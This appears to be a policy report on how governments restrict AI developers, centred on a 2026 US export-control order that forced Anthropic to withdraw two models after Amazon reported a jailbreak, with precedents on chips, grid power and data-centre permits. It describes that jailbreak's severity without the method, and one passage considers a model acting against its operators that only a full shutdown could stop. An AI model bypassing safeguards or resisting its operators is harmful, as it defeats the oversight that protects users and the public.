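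Travel restrictions followed the same logic. Since early 2026 some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, officials began telling some AI and chip executives in September that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Exit rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens who have broken export or technology-transfer rules from leaving if they may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. These measures also make a tougher policy at home less risky for Beijing, because engineers who dislike it will find it harder to leave.

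On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep selling to foreign customers. It also exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

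AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry was partly trying to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. That is a real safety concern, but export controls do not address such systems inside China. Anthropic's Mythos model had worried Beijing because of its potential use in cyberattacks, and Chinese companies responded by trying to build their own versions. In July the authorities had also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. None of these measures would require a developer to stop building or running a model in China.

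Beijing does restrict AI at home when it worries about content or personal data. In 2018, it had some of ByteDance's apps suspended. In 2026, rules on AI that imitates people led several large platforms to suspend their role-play features until they had checked them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That September, the CAC was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). Sending Chinese users' data to an American company resembles what made Didi a target. If the CAC punishes DeepSeek as it punished Didi, that will show that even a celebrated AI developer has lost its protection. A quiet warning would fit Zhang's prediction better.

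## The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, three days after their launch. No US government had previously used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Three weeks earlier, President Trump had called off a voluntary scheme for examining new models because he feared it might make the country lose its lead over China.

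### The Pentagon dispute

The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear about AI to win regulation that suited it. The more serious quarrel was over a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

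In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to an American company before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic challenged the label in court, and it could still build what it liked and sell it to everyone else.

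Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced the first version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access first to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk.

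The two sides then disagreed over who else could use Mythos. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. The company later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The White House says it threatened export controls over this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says the company cut the firm off without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code security, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

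### The executive order

Officials had meanwhile drafted an executive order that would let the government examine powerful models before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

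The postponement may have had other causes too. Several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. The main change was to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the May draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The rest was nearly the same, so the fear of losing to China delayed the order by 12 days and shortened a voluntary review.

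Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government early access and work with it to choose the first outside users. The section on these models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But a later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary scheme, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

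### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the Fable launch several times and heard no objection.

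The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should block. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised it in passing on a call about something else and told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that they were told Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning.

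On Friday morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. Anthropic says officials called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. Amodei had three calls with officials and argued that the flaw was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. Trump had personally authorised it, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check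 its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone, leaving its older models online.

### How serious was the flaw?

The government's account comes mainly from Sacks, by then an outside adviser, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access.

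Anthropic says the method led Fable 5 to identify a few minor software weaknesses and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

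Anthropic's account of the flaw's severity has more support than the government's. Anthropic named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. If a Chinese model could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop a foreign attacker.

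However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose whom to show the report. Officials may also have had information they could not share. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were worried about a group gaining access to Mythos, though Semafor couldn't establish which group or how. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

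Both sides agree that Amodei did not withdraw the models when officials asked on Friday, but Anthropic denies the alleged refusal to fix the problem. Within 18 days it had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic could hardly have built it within the 90-minute deadline, so it could comply only by withdrawing the models. Officials then reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to make.

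Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. A source told Axios that an agreed scale might have prevented the export controls, according to *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

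But developers would prefer low scores for their own products, so the government would need capable testers of its own. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan.

### The legal instrument

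The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing rules and lists. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. The department also used this method to restrict Nvidia's chip sales in 2022.

Such letters are also easy to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but not necessarily the letters that make a licence compulsory.

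Lawyers doubted that the letter fitted the law. The regulation it cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's order applied to all foreign nationals and that he didn't identify any military-intelligence use. These letters normally concern particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

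The letter also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had held the consultation and given the public notice that the law requires (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office).

The biggest doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a French engineer in Texas the secret design of a controlled machine counts as exporting the design to France. An AI model's closest equivalent to a design is its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. A person who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, which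 stay on servers Anthropic controls.

The Commerce Department's own rules make its position harder to defend. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

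The department could answer that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because foreign developers can copy the model's abilities by distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can often reconstruct a program's source code, the version its programmers wrote, from the version that runs on a computer. Yet under the rules, giving the running version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

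Rozenshtein suggested another basis for the order, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as answers that help someone build a cyber weapon. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

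The Commerce Department still acted about a day after Jassy's call, despite its doubtful authority. Bank supervisors often delay even when their authority is clear. The order needed one signature and no public money, and officials had been discussing export controls for weeks. Anthropic risked prosecution if it ignored the letter, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later.

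The government's weak legal authority was enough to halt the models because Anthropic obeyed and the order was short. A developer that faced losing its best model permanently would have much more reason to sue, so the legal doubts would matter more in a longer halt. The letter also took the models offline only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that could verify nationality could obey the same letter and keep serving every American.

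### How the controls ended

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

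In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

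These promises closely resemble the voluntary scheme in the June executive order, but refusing to take part now looks riskier. Kessler told the House committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. The letter therefore gave the government more influence over future releases than the executive order had.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

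Some evidence suggests that the order was aimed at Anthropic as a company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. On 22 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released an update to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software weaknesses, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but drew far less pushback. An official had earlier told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they didn't surpass Mythos's level.

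One test score doesn't prove that two models are equally dangerous. OpenAI's release was also part of its work with security companies and researchers, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. The White House denies that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic could also have objected before Fable 5 launched, and they would have had little reason to lift the controls within three weeks.

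The government's treatment of OpenAI's next model is a better check. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. It said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default, and that Sol had not reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety policy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July, after more testing by CAISI.

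| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Sent a legal order backed by penalties | Made a request, which OpenAI accepted |
| When it acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who could use the model at first | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| When wider access was allowed | After about 18 days | After about two weeks |

Officials seem to have been worried about any model with strong cyber abilities. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain the limits on OpenAI's Sol, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Sam Altman sat beside Trump at a G7 meeting the week before the request.

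The comparison is imperfect because members of Congress had asked whether the White House was judging all models by the same standard by the time it approached OpenAI, so restricting Sol also helped the White House look fair. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic, and one person told Axios after the order that "Companies will not screw with the White House."

Bad relations probably made the government harsher with Anthropic but weren't the main reason it acted. Officials complained as much about the company's manner as about the flaw, and one source thought the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warn that a system without published criteria or appeals lets officials favour some companies over others. That risk would exist even if officials had good security reasons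 in both cases.

### What the government gave up

Withdrawing the two models did little harm to the United States, because customers had had only three days to become dependent on them. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and Inquisitr reported that the offer price at its November stock market listing valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion. The order therefore seems to have done the company no lasting financial harm.

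China had little chance to benefit either. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country was close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider, although some foreign customers might treat Chinese models as a backup.

Officials appear to have expected a short interruption. The restriction applied "until further notice", but Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue "should be easily resolved". Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. This is a reason to doubt that the government would have kept the models offline for a year, even if the flaw had proved worse.

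The order's main harm was to US relations with allies. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models. French politicians warned that Washington could cut their country off overnight. If allied governments buy fewer American models, the harm will last much longer than the order did.

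### Restricting users or stopping the work

The order shows that fear of China doesn't always protect a developer. In May Trump cited the lead over China as a reason not to examine models before release, but in June officials' worry that China or other adversaries might use an American model became a reason to restrict it. A government that thinks in relative gains will readily keep a powerful tool from its rival, but it will be less willing to stop its own side from building it.

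The administration didn't apply this logic consistently. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, pointed out that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models. As of July, Kessler's bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, so the action against Anthropic was not part of a general tightening of export controls.

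The government also wanted to secure the technology for its own use. On 5 June the administration issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to ensure no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. When Lutnick began to ease the controls three weeks later, American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first.

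Restricting a model to approved users makes sense if the danger is misuse by criminals or foreign spies. It would work poorly against a model that acted against its operators' wishes, because the model could do that on an approved user's computers too. The government would then have to stop the model everywhere, including inside the company that built it, and perhaps stop the training of its successor. Lutnick ordered neither in his letter. Ball speculated that people who fear AI could threaten humanity's survival might welcome the order for slowing development, but the order had little direct effect on Anthropic's research. The company's foreign employees lost access to two models for two weeks, while its American employees could keep using them and work on the next one.

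## When governments have used electricity, chips and permits

Lutnick's letter did not restrict Anthropic's chips, buildings or electricity. Governments have restricted such physical inputs to computing on their own territory, but mostly for cryptocurrency miners and data centres not yet built. Their reasons were energy, pollution, financial control and industrial policy. No government has publicly cut off a leading AI developer's power or chips because it thought a model was dangerous.

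### China cuts off its Bitcoin miners

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank runs. Computers around the world compete to add each new batch of transactions to a shared record by making huge numbers of guesses at a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. This competition, called mining, runs on chips that do nothing else. Electricity is the main running cost, so Chinese miners gathered near coal plants in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and near hydroelectric dams in Sichuan and Yunnan.

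Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, moved first and told its Bitcoin miners to close by the end of April 2021. On 21 May the State Council's financial stability committee, led by Liu He, called for a nationwide crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. On 9 June officials in one Xinjiang prefecture ordered the miners in an industrial park to shut down the same day. On 18 June Sichuan gave power companies two days to find and cut off 26 suspected mining projects. In September central agencies banned new mining projects and told provinces to phase out the rest.

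The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produces the best-known estimates of where Bitcoin mining happens. It put China's share of the world total at 34.3% in June 2021, 0.0% in July and August, and 22.3% in September, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). Cambridge Judge Business School, which houses the centre, put China's share at 21.11% in data running to January 2022, second only to the United States. The school attributed the recovery to covert mining.

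Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within a month, so some probably never stopped. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, and its data suggest that many had hidden behind overseas proxies until they felt safe, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. But a shutdown did happen, because the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, which proxies can't disguise, fell by about half between mid-May and early July.

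The ban also explains only part of China's decline. Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share was already falling sharply before June, from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Much of the mining moved abroad. Rauchs reported later that year that between April and August 2021 the American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. Kazakhstan's grid soon ran short of power, and in January 2022 its operator cut off miners too.

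Beijing gave up very little by doing this. Miners employed few people, used power that provinces needed to save, and earned a currency that helped wealthy people move money out of the country. No ministry considered Bitcoin strategic, so Chinese officials had little reason to mind if Americans mined more of it. Local governments had more to lose, because miners bought surplus electricity and some officials had promoted them. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party chief of a city in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and for abusing his power to support a mining company. Miners could probably return covertly more easily where local officials didn't check closely.

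A developer training a leading AI model would find a power cut harder to evade than cryptocurrency miners did. A miner can earn coins with a few machines in a warehouse or beside a small dam, but training needs large sites that utilities know about. Serving a finished model is more like mining because it can be spread across smaller sites.

### China restricts its own developers' chips

China has also kept chips from its AI developers. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator, the CAC, reportedly told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The likely aim was to create customers for Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. The government seems to have accepted slower AI progress for a while to depend less on the United States.

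Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to restrict its own developers, if it expects this to make the country stronger. But Beijing gave the order because it wanted to win the race, so the order is little evidence of whether Beijing would withhold chips to prevent an accident. The United States has done nothing comparable at home, and no president has used the Defense Production Act to keep chips from an American AI developer.

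### Texas prepares to disconnect very large users

In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity, some for days, and more than 200 people died. Developers have since rushed to build data centres in the state. By October 2025 large users had asked to connect 205 gigawatts to the Texas grid, up from 56 a year earlier, according to the lawyers Brown, Gerbas and Irvin (2025). Data centres made up 70% of the requests. The total was more than twice the highest demand the grid had ever met, although developers will never build many of these projects.

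Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, lets the grid operator, ERCOT, require utilities to disconnect large users during severe power shortages. ERCOT can use this power on non-critical users of 75 megawatts or more when it has to cut some customers off to prevent a wider collapse, according to Energy Central's *Texas law gives grid operator power to disconnect data centers during crisis*. The rule covers only connections made after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT must also set up a separate scheme that pays large users to reduce demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

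In Texas, for example, a regulator's order requires Crusoe Load Two, a data centre next to a wind farm, to disconnect completely when ERCOT tells it to in a transmission emergency. The rule gives the site 30 minutes to do so, without compensation. The regulator also barred the site from ERCOT's paid schemes, according to White & Case. The companies involved asked for more warning, and ERCOT must now give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

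This is probably the easiest kind of power cut to defend politically, because other electricity users benefit. By a common rule of thumb, one megawatt supplies about 250 Texan homes at peak times, so disconnecting a 300-megawatt data centre would keep the power on in about 75,000 homes. The disconnection rule also applies to every large new user, and engineers decide when to invoke it, so no politician has to single out a company.

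The law wouldn't help much against a dangerous AI model. ERCOT can use it only when the grid is in trouble, and a disconnected data centre can keep computing until its own generators run out of fuel. But the law does require some of the largest new sites to have equipment and procedures for disconnecting within an hour. An official in Texas who wanted to cut power to a known AI site would be limited more by a lack of legal authority than by a lack of practical means.

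### Washington defends xAI's turbines

Three days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, the Justice Department went to court to keep the power on at Colossus 2, an xAI data centre in Memphis. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and is now part of SpaceX. The data centre's electricity comes from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters when regulators don't.

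According to the NAACP's complaint, the companies installed turbines between August and December 2025 without permits. By April there were at least 27, which could generate 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The number later grew to 59, according to *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

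xAI replied that it had followed the regulator's advice. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. The plaintiffs point out that each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorries, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

On 15 June the federal government asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that Congress gave federal and state officials the main responsibility for enforcing the Act, so citizens can't pursue a case that those officials have decided to drop. It adds that the Constitution gives the president the power to execute federal law, and that courts shouldn't review the government's reasons. The Harvard Environmental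 & Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* describes this as the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to get it dismissed.

The government cited both national security and economic dependence. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called the continued operation of xAI's model Grok "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks, and that it had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran. Mississippi's governor warned of serious harm to the state's economy.

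Stanley's declaration makes a stronger case for keeping Grok than for keeping these particular turbines running. Stanley warns that limits on energy or spare computing could harm tools the military uses, but doesn't say, in the passages the motion quotes, that the military's version of Grok depends on the Southaven plant. The Pentagon had already left itself with fewer suppliers by dropping Anthropic earlier in the year. Earthjustice says the case "isn't about national security" and accuses the administration of protecting a rich company from the law.

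Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it. Congress had allowed officials to block a citizen suit only by bringing their own case and pursuing it diligently, and the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't brought one. Brown found the national-security argument irrelevant to the motion. Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit couldn't continue over the government's objection, as Moltzen (2026) describes in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. The government had already tried to appeal in September, before Brown ruled, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

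On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own attempt to end the case and held that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. But an NAACP victory might not stop much computing, because SpaceX is replacing the temporary turbines. It said in July that removing them all would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). In November a state board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

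The state regulator's exemption makes this an imperfect example of reluctance, since federal officials could say they saw no violation to punish. However, the Justice Department claimed the right to end the suit even if xAI was breaking the law. In the same week, one department withdrew an Anthropic product over a security flaw, while another argued that xAI's power supply was too important for a court to interrupt. The military's use of Grok probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that air pollution in Mississippi, unlike a security flaw, doesn't help a foreign rival.

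### States and counties refuse data centres

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. One Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in July. These governments were worried about water, noise, land and electricity bills, and public hostility gave them little reason to hold back.

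New York went furthest. On 4 June its legislature approved a package that included a one-year halt to data center permits, as French (2026) reports in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that made New York the first state with a moratorium. It lasts up to a year, and Hochul cited the threat to utility bills and natural resources, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that the order covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and that large users were asking at the time to connect more than 12 gigawatts to the state's grid.

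AI's supporters feared that other Democrats would copy Hochul, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). Legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, but governors were mostly hesitant. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that in early December Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, supported tighter regulation while environmental campaigners asked for a moratorium. A stricter New York bill was then on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

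The clearest case of someone overruling a moratorium is in Maine, where the state's own governor vetoed one that the legislature had approved before New York's did. The federal government has been more careful about local land use than its support for the industry might suggest. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a federal law to override state AI rules but exempted state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reform. His administration has instead offered developers federal land, which lets them avoid some local refusals.

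National governments have paused new data centres too. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with stricter efficiency requirements. Ireland's grid operator stopped taking new applications around Dublin for several years because the network was full.

All these measures left existing data centres running. The places that adopted them also gave up less than Virginia or Texas would, since those states already have huge clusters and the tax revenue that comes with them. If a developer planned to put 5% of its new capacity in New York and could move four-fifths of that to other states, the moratorium would reduce its planned growth by only 1% and would not affect its current computing.

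### The political cost of each lever

The comparison below is a judgement based on these few cases. It includes an order to withdraw a product, like the one in June, because a government can nearly always try that before using a physical lever.

| Action | Speed | How easily a government can reverse it | Bystanders hurt | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or pause permits | Months or years before computing is affected | Easily, though projects may have moved | Builders, and counties that lose future tax | High, but often popular |
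| Withhold new chips | At once for deliveries; chips already installed keep working | Easily, though the developer has lost time | Few, mainly chip sellers | Low if officials use private letters |
| Cut grid power to a site | Minutes to hours, or longer if the site has generators | Easily after a day, but owners may leave after months | Every other tenant of the site | Very high |
| Order a product withdrawn | Hours, if the company obeys | Within about a day | The product's users | High |

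Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a sudden power cut usually destroys only the work since the last copy, and they can resume when the power returns. A long cut could lead them to move their hardware abroad, as China's Bitcoin miners did.

A reluctant government would probably start by refusing permits, judging by American officials, who have used that power most willingly. Refusing a permit hurts a project that doesn't yet have customers, and officials can justify it by pointing to electricity bills, without claiming that AI is dangerous. Withholding chips would probably come next, because it attracts little attention and doesn't disrupt existing services, although the US federal government would probably have to use the Defense Production Act in a new way to do it.

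Neither would stop a model that is already running. If the danger were immediate, officials would more likely ask the company to withdraw the model, then order it to, and cut the power only if it refused. The government might also prefer to present a pause on new data centres as its response to AI risk, since voters would welcome it and the developer could keep its best model online.

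## Which accidents have made governments act against an industry

Most of the measures governments have taken against data centres were cheap and popular. An accident can lead a government to go much further, sometimes closing part of an industry it was protecting a few months earlier. But most accidents have no such effect, and the number of deaths is a poor predictor of which ones do.

### Focusing events

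The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as separate streams, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis label problem, policy and politics. In the first, the public comes to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. In the third, elections and changes in the public mood follow their own timetable. Major change becomes possible when someone brings the three streams together during what Kingdon called a policy window.

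Policy windows close quickly, and most close with nothing adopted. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so a proposal usually has to exist before the event that creates demand for it.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the accidents and disasters that open these windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign that greater harm is possible. The public and officials also learn of it at almost the same time, which makes it harder for companies and ministries to control the story.

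*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief money, because few organised groups were pressing for safer building. After earthquakes, an organised group of seismologists and engineers steered discussion towards research and prevention. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, six years after a destructive earthquake near Los Angeles.

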